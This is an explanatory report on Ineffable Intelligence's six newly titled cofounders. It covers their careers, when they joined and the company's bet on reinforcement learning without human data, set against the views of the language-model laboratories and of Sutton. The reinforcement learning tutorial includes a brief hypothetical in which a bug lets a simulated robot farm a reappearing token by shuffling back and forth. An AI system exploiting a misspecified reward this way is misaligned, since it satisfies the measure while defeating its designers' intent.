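# Ineffable Intelligence's six "cofounders" (September 2026): who they are and what their hiring shows

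## The September 2026 report and the company behind it

On 7 September 2026 the business magazine Fortune reported that Ineffable Intelligence, a London company trying to build AI more capable than any human, had taken on six "cofounders". The company already had a founder, David Silver, formerly a leading researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) lists four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues (Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki, Lasse Espeholt and Junhyuk Oh), along with Alexandre Laterre of the AI company InstaDeep and Heather Gorham of the venture capital firm Flying Fish.

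The appointments came to light because all six had changed their LinkedIn profiles. Ineffable confirmed only that it had hired them and declined to comment further. Kahn took the job descriptions of Espeholt and Gorham from their own profiles, and reported no start dates, salaries or shareholdings for anyone. The company supplied a photograph of Silver with the six, which Fortune captioned as the seven cofounders, so it probably approved of the six using that title. Silver does not consider George Rose, the entrepreneur who registered the business, a cofounder.

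### Silver and his company

Silver has spent most of his career on reinforcement learning, training in which a system tries actions and adjusts to earn more of a numerical reward. He earned his doctorate at the University of Alberta in 2009, and the university's *deepmind is ready and set to go* traces AlphaGo, the program that made him famous, to his work there. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, counts him among DeepMind's first employees in 2010; he already knew Demis Hassabis, one of its founders, from university.

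AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaZero then played Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi at a superhuman level, and MuZero later mastered a range of games without knowing their rules at the start. Silver also worked on AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, and on AlphaProof, which solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), published by Lightspeed, one of the company's two lead investors, presents this career as the steady removal of human help from AI. That is a fair description of the game-playing systems, but it leaves out Gemini, Google's family of language models, which learns from human text and whose first paper, in 2023, lists Silver as an author.

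DeepMind told its staff in January 2026 that Silver was leaving. He had been on sabbatical for some months and never formally returned. According to Companies House, the British company register, Ineffable was formed in November 2025 and Silver became a director on 16 January 2026. Some accounts also date his departure to November, probably because he was already on sabbatical. He remains a professor at University College London.

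The company introduced itself to the public on 27 April 2026 by announcing that it had raised $1.1 billion in a seed round, the largest Europe had seen. A seed round is usually a young company's first substantial sale of shares, when investors have little to judge except the people and the idea. Most seed rounds raise a few million dollars.

Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from the company's own lawyers, gives a post-money valuation of $5.1 billion, which headlines rounded to $5 billion. A post-money valuation is the value of the whole company, including the new investment. Without the $1.1 billion in cash, the company was valued at $4 billion, which in April 2026 can only have reflected Silver, his team and their prospects. If all the money bought new shares, the investors together now own about 22% of the company (1.1 divided by 5.1).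 The valuation is based on what this small group agreed to pay for a minority stake, and no wider market has tested it.

Two American venture capital firms, Sequoia and Lightspeed, led the round. Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) gives the fullest list of the other investors: the chipmaker Nvidia, Google, DST Global, Index, Flying Fish, EQT Ventures, Evantic Capital, BOND Capital, the Wellcome Trust (a British medical charity), and two arms of the British state. Google therefore owns shares in a company whose senior staff, at least, came largely from Google's own laboratory. Silver has promised to give away, through the charity Founders Pledge, everything he makes from his shares. Tech.eu expects this to come to several billion dollars, though the amount depends entirely on the company's success.

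The British government's disclosed investment is small. The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, put in $20 million, according to Muvija M for Reuters, or £15 million, according to Symcox (2026) in *UK’s Ineffable Intelligence raises largest European seed round in history*. That is under 2% of the round and, at the agreed price, about 0.4% of the company. Sovereign AI (2026), a government unit that works like a venture capital fund, announced its investment without naming a sum. It also offers the companies it backs help that private funds cannot easily match, including time on the country's largest AI supercomputers and assistance with visas. These may matter more than the cash to a laboratory that needs both computing power and foreign researchers. Ministers presented the investment as a way to keep such companies in Britain. New Business' *Ineffable Intelligence* (2026)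 repeats the government's hopes for breakthroughs in science, medicine and engineering, which at this stage rest only on the company's proposed method.

Ineffable has since announced a collaboration with NVIDIA on hardware for reinforcement learning and a deal with Google Cloud for computing power. Stanciuc (2026) reported the Google Cloud deal in June in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. The Next Web's *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (2026), published the same day as Fortune's report, described a company with no product. By early December 2026, no product, research paper from the company or further funding round appears to have become public.

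That silence is weak evidence of whether the work is going well. The forecasting company FutureSearch puts the median date for a first public result, paper or demonstration at November 2027, with a range from April 2027 to September 2029. It gives a 51% chance that the first headline result will come from games or simulated environments, as Silver's earlier successes did, and a 22% chance that there will be no headline result by 2028. On those estimates, one should expect no public results seven months after launch. Without them, anyone judging the company in 2026, including anyone deciding whether to join it, has to go by its plan and its people.

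### What the company wants to build

Ineffable describes its mission as making "first contact with superintelligence". The idea goes back at least to 1964, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) quotes Good's argument that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Superintelligence now means AI that exceeds the best humans across virtually all intellectual tasks. Some people use a higher threshold, and Kahn allows for a system smarter than all of humanity put together.

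A program that beats everyone at Go does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. Ineffable has to build something more general. Its goal is a "superlearner", a system that would discover knowledge from its own experience without human data, beginning with basic motor skills and ending with intellectual breakthroughs. No such system exists, and most of what is publicly known about the goal comes from Silver and from people who have invested in him.

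### How reinforcement learning works

The agent is the system that observes, acts and learns. Its environment is whatever it acts on. In research this is often a simulator, a program that imitates a game board or a robot's surroundings and calculates the result of each action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. For a very simple problem the policy can be a short table, but in modern systems it is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. After each action the simulator returns a new observation and a reward, which is a positive or negative number. Kahn compares the process to operant conditioning in psychology, where an animal repeats actions that have earned it food.

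Grabbing the largest reward within reach is often a bad plan, since a move that costs something now may pay off later. Researchers therefore usually have the agent maximise a discounted sum of rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ the reward for the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose. The closer it is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to distant rewards. A factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite for an agent that never stops. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

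Suppose a simulated robot stands in a corridor. One step to its left lies a token worth 2. Three steps to its right lies a token worth 6, but the first two of those steps cost 1 each in battery charge. Picking up either token ends the attempt. With γ at 0.9, the two routes compare as follows:

- Left: G = 2
- Right: G = −1 + (0.9 × −1) + (0.81 × 6) = −1 − 0.9 + 4.86 = 2.96

Going right is better. But with γ at 0.5, the right-hand route is worth −1 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 0, and the robot should take the nearer token. The two cases differ only in γ, which sets how much future rewards count.

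The robot has none of this information at the start. Suppose its first policy is to go left half the time and right half the time, continuing until it finds a token. With γ at 0.9, it averages 2.48 per attempt. Trips to the right come out 0.48 above that average and trips to the left 0.48 below, so the learning algorithm makes "right" a little more probable and "left" a little less. Once the robot goes right eight times in ten, its average has risen to about 2.77. After enough repetitions, it will go right almost every time, without being given the better token's location. But it has to try going right to learn this. A robot whose first policy always went left would keep collecting 2 indefinitely.

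Simulators are appealing because of this dependence on trial and error. A simulated robot can fail a million times without breaking anything, and researchers can run thousands of copies at once, faster than real time. Lightspeed's main argument for the company is that agents produce their own data by acting, so the data won't run out as human writing might. Lightspeed is right about the quantity, but whether the experience is worth learning from depends on the simulator and the reward, and people normally create both.

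Princeton's *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning* notes that people usually write the reward by hand, and that a badly specified reward can lead to behaviour nobody intended. In the corridor, for example, if a programming error made the left-hand token reappear every second step without ending the attempt, the robot could collect a discounted total reward of about 10.5 by shuffling back and forth. It would learn to do that because reward is its only measure of success.

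In games for two or more players, the agent also needs an opponent. In self-play, it trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponent starts as a beginner too and improves along with it. This requires no human players or records of human games, and it is how AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go. However, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 paper on training with less human input, points out that self-play can keep producing the same narrow range of experience. For example, two copies with the same blind spot will not exploit it in each other's play.

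### Copying people and predicting text

Imitation learning starts from recordings of human behaviour instead. Each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it, and training adjusts the policy until it does the same. If most people in the corridor turned left, an imitating robot would turn left too. It would learn quickly and avoid much of the trial and error, which is an advantage when errors have serious consequences. But it could not find out that turning right was better, because its training contains no rewards to compare.

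Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, begin in a similar way, with text in place of actions. In the first phase, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of human writing. Given "Paris is the capital of", it should assign a high probability to "France". *The New Associationism* (2026) points out that the labels in such training need not come from a human annotator, because a trivial operation can extract them from the raw data. Here, that operation is hiding the next word and using it as the answer. The method therefore works on almost any text without annotation, but the model still learns to match what people wrote.

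A second phase, post-training, does use reinforcement learning. Kahn describes the version in which human evaluators give a model's answers a thumbs up or thumbs down, and training makes the approved kind more likely. That account is now incomplete. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* sorts training methods for language models into five levels by how much continuing human involvement they need, and human judgment of individual answers belongs to the lowest level. Higher up, the reward no longer depends on human evaluation, as when a program checks whether code runs or a proof is valid. Higher still, the system generates its own tasks. Even then, according to the paper, human influence has not disappeared, since people may still have made the original models, tools and environments.

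Ineffable and the large laboratories all use reinforcement learning, but Ineffable has a different starting point. Silver holds that a system built on human text remains limited by what humans know. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which Huang and Lin wrote for Sequoia, accordingly describes a superlearner with no pretraining. Another investor, EQT Ventures, imagines it rediscovering language, science and mathematics for itself before going beyond them, in *on a mission to make first contact with superintelligence*. By comparison, AlphaZero only had to discover how to play board games well, and its designers had given it the rules.

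## The six people, their earlier work and their new jobs

At Ineffable, Oh and Czarnecki direct the research, Espeholt and Laterre direct the engineering, and Apps and Gorham handle much of the rest, from planning projects to raising money. FutureSearch estimated in August 2026 that the company employed roughly 20 to 50 people. At that size, several of the six probably do research or write code as well as manage.

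Apps, Czarnecki and Oh all worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the program that played StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), published in Nature, describes the program, and all four men are among the paper's 42 authors. Kahn writes that AlphaStar could beat the best human players. Google DeepMind (2019) claimed a little less, that it ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server, so a few players may still have been better.

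The Next Web overstated the AlphaStar connection when it described Ineffable as rebuilding one particular team from one era of DeepMind. Espeholt, Laterre and Gorham did not co-author the AlphaStar paper. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the paper's first author, Oriol Vinyals, left DeepMind in August 2026 to start a different company, Discovery Loop.

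### Junhyuk Oh and Wojciech Czarnecki: research

Junhyuk Oh will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable, and he has worked on the subject for his whole career. His entry in dblp, a public index of computer science papers, starts in 2015 and includes his 2018 doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan. The thesis was about making reinforcement learning more efficient, so that an agent needs less trial and error to learn a task.

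He tried several approaches to that problem in his early papers. In 2015 he and his colleagues trained a network to predict the next images in an Atari video game from the player's actions. An agent with such a model can work out some consequences of an action before trying it. The Value Prediction Network followed two years later. It plans ahead by predicting future rewards instead of future images, which are harder to predict.

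*Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) trains an agent to repeat past decisions that turned out better than it had predicted. In the corridor example, a robot that had once reached the more valuable token by chance would practise that route instead of relying on chance to get there again. Oh released the code for several of these papers on GitHub, where his profile described him as a research scientist at DeepMind in London.

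According to Kahn, Oh was the reinforcement learning lead on AlphaStar. The Nature paper credits its first 18 authors, including Oh and Czarnecki, with equal contributions, so the author list does not show who led what. The dblp entry lists ten works that Oh and Silver wrote together, from 2018 to 2025.

Most of those ten concern meta-learning, which uses learning to find the rule by which other agents learn. Kahn says that in 2025 Oh was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, but Oh, Czarnecki, Silver and four others had already published *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* in 2020. The 2025 paper, which appeared in Nature, introduced DiscoRL, a machine-discovered learning rule that beat existing rules on Atari games. Kahn infers from Oh's appointment that Ineffable will automate part of its own research. That's a reasonable guess,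 but the company has not confirmed it.

Some of Oh's recent work does not fit the company's stated aim of doing without human data. In 2025 he, Silver and others published *DataRater*, on learning which examples in a dataset are worth training on. He also worked on training from positive and negative feedback.

Czarnecki will oversee the science team. The division of work between Czarnecki and Oh is not public. Oh may report to Czarnecki, since reinforcement learning is the company's whole method and a science team would normally include the people who work on it, but Oh could also run a separate group.

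The paper index dblp gives Czarnecki's affiliation as the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, Poland (*Wojciech Czarnecki 0001*). Another index, ML Anthology, lists two papers that he and Silver wrote with colleagues in 2017 (*Czarnecki, Wojciech Marian*).

One of these, *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, dealt with a common problem in which an agent in a large world may act for a long time without receiving any reward, leaving it little to learn from. The researchers gave the agent extra tasks to learn alongside the main one, such as predicting what was about to happen, so that it could keep learning in the meantime. The other paper was about training the parts of a neural network separately. Normally each part must wait for a correction that travels back through the rest of the network. The new method predicted the correction, so each part could adjust at once.

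At DeepMind, Czarnecki specialised in settings where several agents must cooperate or compete. Besides AlphaStar, his best-known work there is a team of agents that learned to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. DeepMind published that work in 2019. His specialism suits Ineffable's plan, since Silver intends to put agents into simulations where they pursue goals and collaborate, as the technology news site GeekWire reported in April 2026.

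Czarnecki's later paper *On the Limitations of the Elo* (2023) is less famous but bears on a practical problem for any such project. Elo, the rating system used in chess, gives every player one number and assumes that gaps in skill add up, so that A's results against B and B's results against C are enough to calculate how A will do against C. Czarnecki and his coauthors argued that in real games the better player usually does come out ahead all along the chain (A beats B, B beats C, A beats C), but the sizes of the gaps don't add up as Elo requires. Researchers who train agents against one another need to know whether this week's version is better than last week's, and an inaccurate rating can mislead them.

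### Lasse Espeholt and Alexandre Laterre: engineering

According to his LinkedIn profile, Espeholt is in charge of "compute, infrastructure, and engineering strategy". Compute means processing power, in practice large numbers of specialised chips and the hours available on them.

Espeholt's Google Research staff page, *Lasse Espeholt*, lists IMPALA (2018) and SEED RL (2020), two systems for training reinforcement learning agents across many machines at once. Kahn and The Next Web both identify him by MetNet, a 2020 Google system that forecasts rain and snow a few hours ahead, but the two training systems are probably more relevant to Ineffable. The company wants to train agents on a vast amount of simulated experience, so it needs someone who has built such systems, and few people have.

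The same page shows that Espeholt has worked on an unusually wide range of topics. In 2015 he worked on training neural networks to answer questions about documents, and in 2016 on generating images. He helped build Google Research Football (2019), a simulated football game with realistic physics in which researchers can train and compare agents.

He and Czarnecki also coauthored a 2019 paper on training one agent to do many tasks. Atari scores vary widely, so a good result might be 20 points in one game and 20,000 in another. If a single agent trains on both, the larger rewards dominate its learning and it neglects the low-scoring game. The researchers rescaled the rewards to give each game a comparable influence. One trained policy then exceeded median human performance across 57 Atari games, whereas researchers had usually trained a separate agent for each game. A superlearner would have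 to handle far more than video games, but this result is a modest example of the generality that Ineffable wants.

Laterre will oversee research engineering, which covers the software for running experiments, including training code, simulators and tools for measuring results. He is the only one of the five technical hires who did not come through Google. He was head of research at InstaDeep, an AI company founded in Tunis and based in London. BioNTech, the German company known for its Covid-19 vaccine, bought InstaDeep in 2023.

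InstaDeep now does a good deal of biology, but it also has a long record in reinforcement learning, and Laterre is credited on much of that work. InstaDeep's *Research Papers* includes two examples from 2021. One is Mava, a software framework for training several agents together across many machines. The other is a study of meta-gradients, a technique for automatically adjusting a learning algorithm's settings while it runs. Oh and Silver had published on the same technique the year before.

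ML Anthology's *Laterre, Alexandre* also lists Jumanji, a collection of fast simulated environments, and SPO, a planning method, both from 2024. An agent using SPO simulates many possible futures, drops the unpromising ones, copies the promising ones, and uses those that remain to improve its policy. The simulations can run in parallel, so the method suits modern chips. As head of research, Laterre may have supervised some of this work rather than written it himself, but supervising such work is close to what Ineffable has hired him to do.

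### Chris Apps: managing the research

Apps will lead "mission acceleration", which is not a standard job title and which Ineffable has not explained. At DeepMind he was a technical programme and research delivery lead, a role Kahn describes as managing the large teams behind many of the company's breakthroughs. Before that, he helped run technology transformation programmes at the bank Barclays and the consultancy Deloitte. Such programmes typically replace an organisation's old computer systems and the working habits associated with them.

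Research management is easy to overlook because little of it appears in published papers. In a project with dozens of people, one group's experiment may depend on software that another group has not finished, and several groups may want the same chips in the same week. Researchers can also keep refining a part of the problem that no longer matters to the result. A programme manager keeps track of all this and may not invent any of the methods.

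*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) gives a rare written description of the job. The paper introduced Gato, a DeepMind network that can carry out hundreds of different tasks, and it credits each contributor separately. Its primary project manager, Mahyar Bordbar, drew out the team's main goals, tracked progress, organised presentations and feedback, and coordinated resource planning, which in an AI laboratory is largely about who gets the computing power.

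Apps received more credit for AlphaStar than for Genie, a 2024 system that generates interactive worlds. DeepMind's manuscript of the AlphaStar paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, lists him second to last, next to Silver, with a mark for equal contribution. Papers in this field usually list a project's senior people last, so his colleagues evidently thought he had played a large part. His role in Genie was smaller. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) credits him with project management in a list of partial contributors and advisers. That experience is relevant because Ineffable will need many simulated worlds, but it doesn't make Apps an expert in building them.

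"Mission acceleration" is probably much the same work under a grander name. At a company this size, it may also include work that a DeepMind manager could leave to other departments, such as hiring.

### Heather Gorham and the first cheque

Gorham is the only one of the six without a background in AI research or in managing it. According to her page on The Org, a directory of company staff, she was a market analyst at the chipmaker onsemi, where she made economic forecasts for the semiconductor business, and an associate at the bank J.P. Morgan, where she dealt with technology companies. She then joined Flying Fish Partners and was a non-voting observer on the boards of two of the start-ups it follows, NomadGo and Variational AI.

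Flying Fish is a small Seattle venture capital firm that invests in young AI companies. According to F4 Fund, which publishes profiles of investors, Heather Redman, Geoff Harris and Frank Chang founded it in 2016. It manages less than $250 million, under a quarter of what Ineffable raised in one round. Most of what is known about its investment in Ineffable comes from an interview in which GeekWire asked Chang how such a small firm had got into one of the most sought-after investments of the year.

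The connection began with Phaidra, a Seattle AI company whose founders include two former DeepMind engineers, Jim Gao and Vedavyas Panneershelvam. Flying Fish was one of Phaidra's first investors, in 2020. The firm got to know other former DeepMind employees through Phaidra's founders, and it began holding coffee meetings and dinners for AI researchers in London. Chang had heard that members of a WhatsApp group for former DeepMind staff posted about which Flying Fish dinner they had been invited to. He has an interest in crediting the firm's patience and charm, but the firm did get to invest.

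Gorham made the first approach to Silver. She and Chang then built a relationship with him, and they discussed a possible company's goals, strategy and potential recruits. If Chang's account is right, Gorham helped plan the business before she worked for it.

Flying Fish wrote Ineffable's first cheque about four months before GeekWire's article, so around the end of 2025. The company was already incorporated, but Silver had not yet become a director. Flying Fish invested again in the seed round, writing the largest cheque in its history, though Chang would not give the amount. Much of that money came through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate fund for investors who want a share of one particular company. Such a vehicle lets the firm buy a much larger stake than its ordinary funds could sensibly afford.

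By the end of April 2026 Gorham had moved to Ineffable herself. According to her LinkedIn profile, she works on "compute, fundraising, and operations" and helped secure the agreement with Google Cloud. Kahn says the deal was announced in July, but Stanciuc had reported it in June. Both Gorham and Espeholt have "compute" in their job descriptions. The most likely division is that Espeholt decides what computing power the company needs and how to use it, while Gorham negotiates for it and raises the money.

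Accounts differ on when she approached Silver. Kahn says early 2024 and cites GeekWire for the story, but GeekWire gives no year. It says she wrote to him after he published "The Era of Experience", an essay arguing that AI will need to learn from its own experience because human data are running out. Silver and the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton published that essay in April 2025. The Next Web combines the two versions and says Gorham responded to the essay in early 2024, before it was published.

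GeekWire's version is better supported because its reporter was in touch with Chang, while Kahn relied on GeekWire. In that version, her first message came no more than about eight months before the first cheque. She may have had earlier contact with Silver in 2024, with the essay prompting a second approach, but nobody has reported this.

Her title at Flying Fish also varies. Kahn calls her a partner. GeekWire says she was a principal when she contacted Silver, and StartupIntros' *Heather Gorham*, another directory page, still listed her as one in March 2026. F4 Fund lists her as a venture partner. In most venture firms, a principal finds and assesses investments but ranks below the partners, who make the final decisions. A venture partner often works with the firm part-time. She may well have been a principal when she approached Silver and a venture partner later, which Kahn could have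 shortened to "partner". Either way, she ranked below the firm's managing partners, who include its three founders.

### When they joined

At least four of the six joined before the summer of 2026, although The Next Web wrote that all six had arrived "this summer". On 27 April, the day Ineffable announced its funding, Quartz reported, citing Bloomberg, that Czarnecki, Espeholt and Oh were on the leadership team. The article survives in a repost, QOSHE's *Ex-DeepMind researcher raises $1.1B seed round for London AI startup Ineffable Intelligence* (2026). GeekWire placed Gorham on the "founding team" the same week. Lightspeed's investment announcement said that many of the team had worked with Silver for years, without naming them. FutureSearch's August forecast also places Oh, Czarnecki and Espeholt at the company.

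The news in September was therefore mainly the "cofounder" title. Not all of the LinkedIn updates were new, since GeekWire had reported Gorham's new job from her profile in April. Her later update probably changed only the wording.

It is harder to tell when Apps and Laterre joined, because there is no known public mention of either at Ineffable before September. Laterre is an author of a genomics paper dated December 2025 in InstaDeep's *Research Papers*. He was probably still at InstaDeep shortly before then, but papers often appear some time after an author has left. Both men could have joined in the summer, as The Next Web reported, or months earlier.

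Someone on the leadership team in April may not have started work by then. British employers often put departing senior staff on garden leave, during which they are still paid but may not work for a competitor. FutureSearch says this usually lasts three to six months, so a researcher who resigned from DeepMind at the end of January might have become free to start between the end of April and the end of July.

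FutureSearch also mentions a reported 12-month ban on former Google employees soliciting their old colleagues. The terms of Silver's contract are not public, but if it contains such a clause and the 12 months began in January 2026, the ban would have been in force when each of his DeepMind hires became public. These clauses generally restrict the recruiter and may not prevent a former colleague from getting in touch first.

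On 27 August 2026, Nolan described Czarnecki in Fortune as "now chief technology officer at Fundamental", but eleven days later the same magazine reported that he was leading Ineffable's science team. Fundamental is a start-up with quite different aims from Ineffable's. It came out of secrecy in February 2026 with $255 million in funding and a model called Nexus, which handles data in rows and columns, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fundamental launches with $255M and an AI model optimized for tabular data* (2026).

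The Next Web noticed the contradiction but didn't resolve it. The April report mostly does, because it placed Czarnecki at Ineffable four months before Nolan's article. He probably left DeepMind for Fundamental and then moved to Ineffable by the spring, and Nolan probably used an old description.

Other evidence for Czarnecki's time at Fundamental is thin. Salesforce Ventures, an investor in the company, names Jeremy Fraenkel, Marta Garnelo and Gabriel Suissa as Fundamental's leaders and does not mention him. He may have already left, or he may never have held the post. He published a paper with Garnelo in 2023, so the move is plausible. If he did join Fundamental, Ineffable hired him from another start-up, not from DeepMind.

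## Three views of how to build superintelligence

All five technical people among the six have worked on reinforcement learning projects. Kahn notes that other new AI laboratories also aim at superintelligence, but Ineffable has committed to this one method of reaching it. The large laboratories apply reinforcement learning to models that have already learned from human writing, but Silver wants to leave that writing out. Richard Sutton, who taught Silver at the University of Alberta, shares his distrust of human data but doubts that a simulated world can replace the real one.

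### Silver: learning everything from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) set out most of the reasoning behind Ineffable a year before its launch. Silver and Sutton grant that language models can do a wider range of things than earlier systems, since one model can write a poem, solve a physics problem and summarise a contract. But they argue that a system that imitates people will become competent at most of what people do and probably won't go far beyond it. Existing text doesn't contain theorems that nobody has proved, and they thought that laboratories had already used up most of the text that could still improve a strong model, or soon would.

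They conclude that AI needs data that improve as the system improves, which a fixed collection of text cannot do. An agent's own experience can improve this way because a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never does. For example, a chess beginner who plays against himself sees only beginners' positions until he gets better.

Their main example is AlphaProof. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by human mathematicians over many years, then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

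Silver and Sutton make a similar argument about rewards. In much of the post-training of language models, a person judges an answer without seeing what would happen if someone acted on it, so the model gets no reward for an idea that the judge underrates, even if the idea would have worked well. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. A person's opinion can be a grounded reward if it is based on the result, such as a rating of a cake by someone who has eaten it rather than by an expert who has only read the recipe.

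Their most persuasive argument is historical. A model that learned to reason from people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one that learned from people of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past these ideas by testing them against the world, and today's writing presumably contains errors nobody has noticed yet. This is a good reason to let a system run experiments, but a weaker one to keep human writing away from it, because the physicists who replaced Newton's mechanics had all learned it first.

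Ineffable's plan goes further than the essay. Silver and Sutton wrote that agents would learn "predominantly" from experience, and AlphaProof began with human proofs and AlphaStar by copying human replays. The superlearner would start without human examples, according to Huang and Lin, whose firm co-led the seed round. Index Ventures, another investor, writes in *The Superlearner* that the company's thesis is that human knowledge is itself the ceiling on intelligence. Both firms stand to profit if others come to believe this, so their statements are better evidence of what Silver told them than of whether he is right. Their statements match the view that The Decoder, a technology news site, attributed to Silver when he left DeepMind.

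The best evidence for dropping human data comes from Go. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had first learned from human games, while its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by self-play. Huang and Lin put their Elo ratings at about 3,700 and more than 5,000. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,300 points below an opponent should expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(1300/400)) ≈ 0.0006

per game, or about one win in 1,800.

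Huang and Lin credit this gain to removing the human games and relying on self-play, but DeepMind had also changed other things. Its 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, also rates AlphaGo Master, a version that started by learning from human games but shared most of Zero's newer design. Master reached 4,858 and Zero 5,185, so dropping the human games, along with some hand-designed inputs, accounts for perhaps 330 points of the improvement. This still supports Silver's view, but Go has short, exact rules and a definite winner at the end of every game, which is true of few other subjects.

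EQT Ventures cites evolution as a precedent because it produced minds capable of mathematics with nothing to imitate and only survival as feedback. Evolution does show that this is possible, but it took billions of years and a whole planet. People also developed modern mathematics over many generations, each learning from teachers and books what earlier ones had worked out.

Ineffable intends to supply the experience through simulation. Huang and Lin describe an agent learning in "a world built to teach it". Fast AI Jobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes* (2026) lists that job as one of three vacancies at the company in November. The job title suggests something more ambitious than a game, though the listing gives no details of what the universes would contain.

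### The language-model laboratories: starting from what people know

The case for human text begins with the fact that an untrained system rarely succeeds at anything difficult, so it has few rewards to learn from. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, with ten options at each step and only one of them right. An agent choosing at random would succeed on average once in 10²⁰ attempts, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion attempts a second.

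Now suppose a model has read how people do similar things and picks the right option 80% of the time. Its chance of getting all 20 steps right is 0.8²⁰, which is about 1.2%, or roughly one attempt in 87. The model then succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to start improving its success rate.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that human data reduced the need for this kind of exploration. They partly regret it, because AlphaZero discovered strategies in chess and Go for itself that people had never used. Self-play also avoids the problem of rare rewards in such games, since one of two beginners wins at Go however badly they both play. A beginner trying to cure a disease has no such opponent, so rewards would be rare.

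The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton and then wrote a response, thinks Sutton draws too sharp a line between imitation and reinforcement learning, which Patel sees as continuous and complementary. A system can copy people first and then improve by trial and error, as AlphaProof did. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data...* gives a better-known defence, from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He compares language models to ghosts distilled from human writing, unlike animals, which learn from experience. He considers refining language models a legitimate way to make progress.

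This route would still be in trouble if laboratories ran out of text and had nothing to replace it. According to The Next Web, the research group Epoch AI estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text (a token is a word or part of one) and expects laboratories to run out of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Laboratories have responded partly by training on synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released a collection of about 10 trillion.

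Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models get worse when they are trained repeatedly on their own output. But Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and their coauthors found that this happens when synthetic text replaces human text, not when it is added to it. So the shortage of human text probably won't stop this route on its own.

A more serious charge is that language models can only recombine what people have already written. Patel, summarising Sutton's position, says a model trained on the text of 1900 could not have come up with relativity. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that agents trained in the human-centred way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge".

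That is no longer tenable, at least in mathematics. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central conjectures, known as restriction and Kakeya, in every dimension. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day there was a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The company gave its account in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

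A month later Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. It uses no randomness, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (the P in GPT stands for "pre-trained").

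These results refute the claim that a model which started from human text cannot find what experts looked for and missed. One can still call the results recombination, since every proof consists of steps that mathematicians already accept, but human proofs are recombination in the same sense, so the word no longer describes a limit.

The results don't show that the human text was necessary. A computer can check a proof, so a model can make many attempts and learn from which ones pass. That is the sort of grounded reward that Silver and Sutton recommended, and Silver could fairly claim the results as a success for trial and error. The language-model laboratories could reply that their models understood a question from 1991 because they had read the mathematics around it, and that no system without human data has done anything comparable. Relativity is also still a harder case than a famous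 conjecture, because Einstein had to find the right question as well as the answer, and only measurements could confirm that he was right.

### Sutton and Javed: learning continually in the real world

Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for founding modern reinforcement learning. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies, the start-up of the video game programmer John Carmack, and founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sutton's opinion that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need new ideas, not more adjustments. Both AlphaZero and chatbots rely on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, so his criticism applies to the methods behind both.

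He had already told Patel that he considers reinforcement learning "basic AI" and that the field is prone to fashions. He does think language makes up about a quarter of intelligence.

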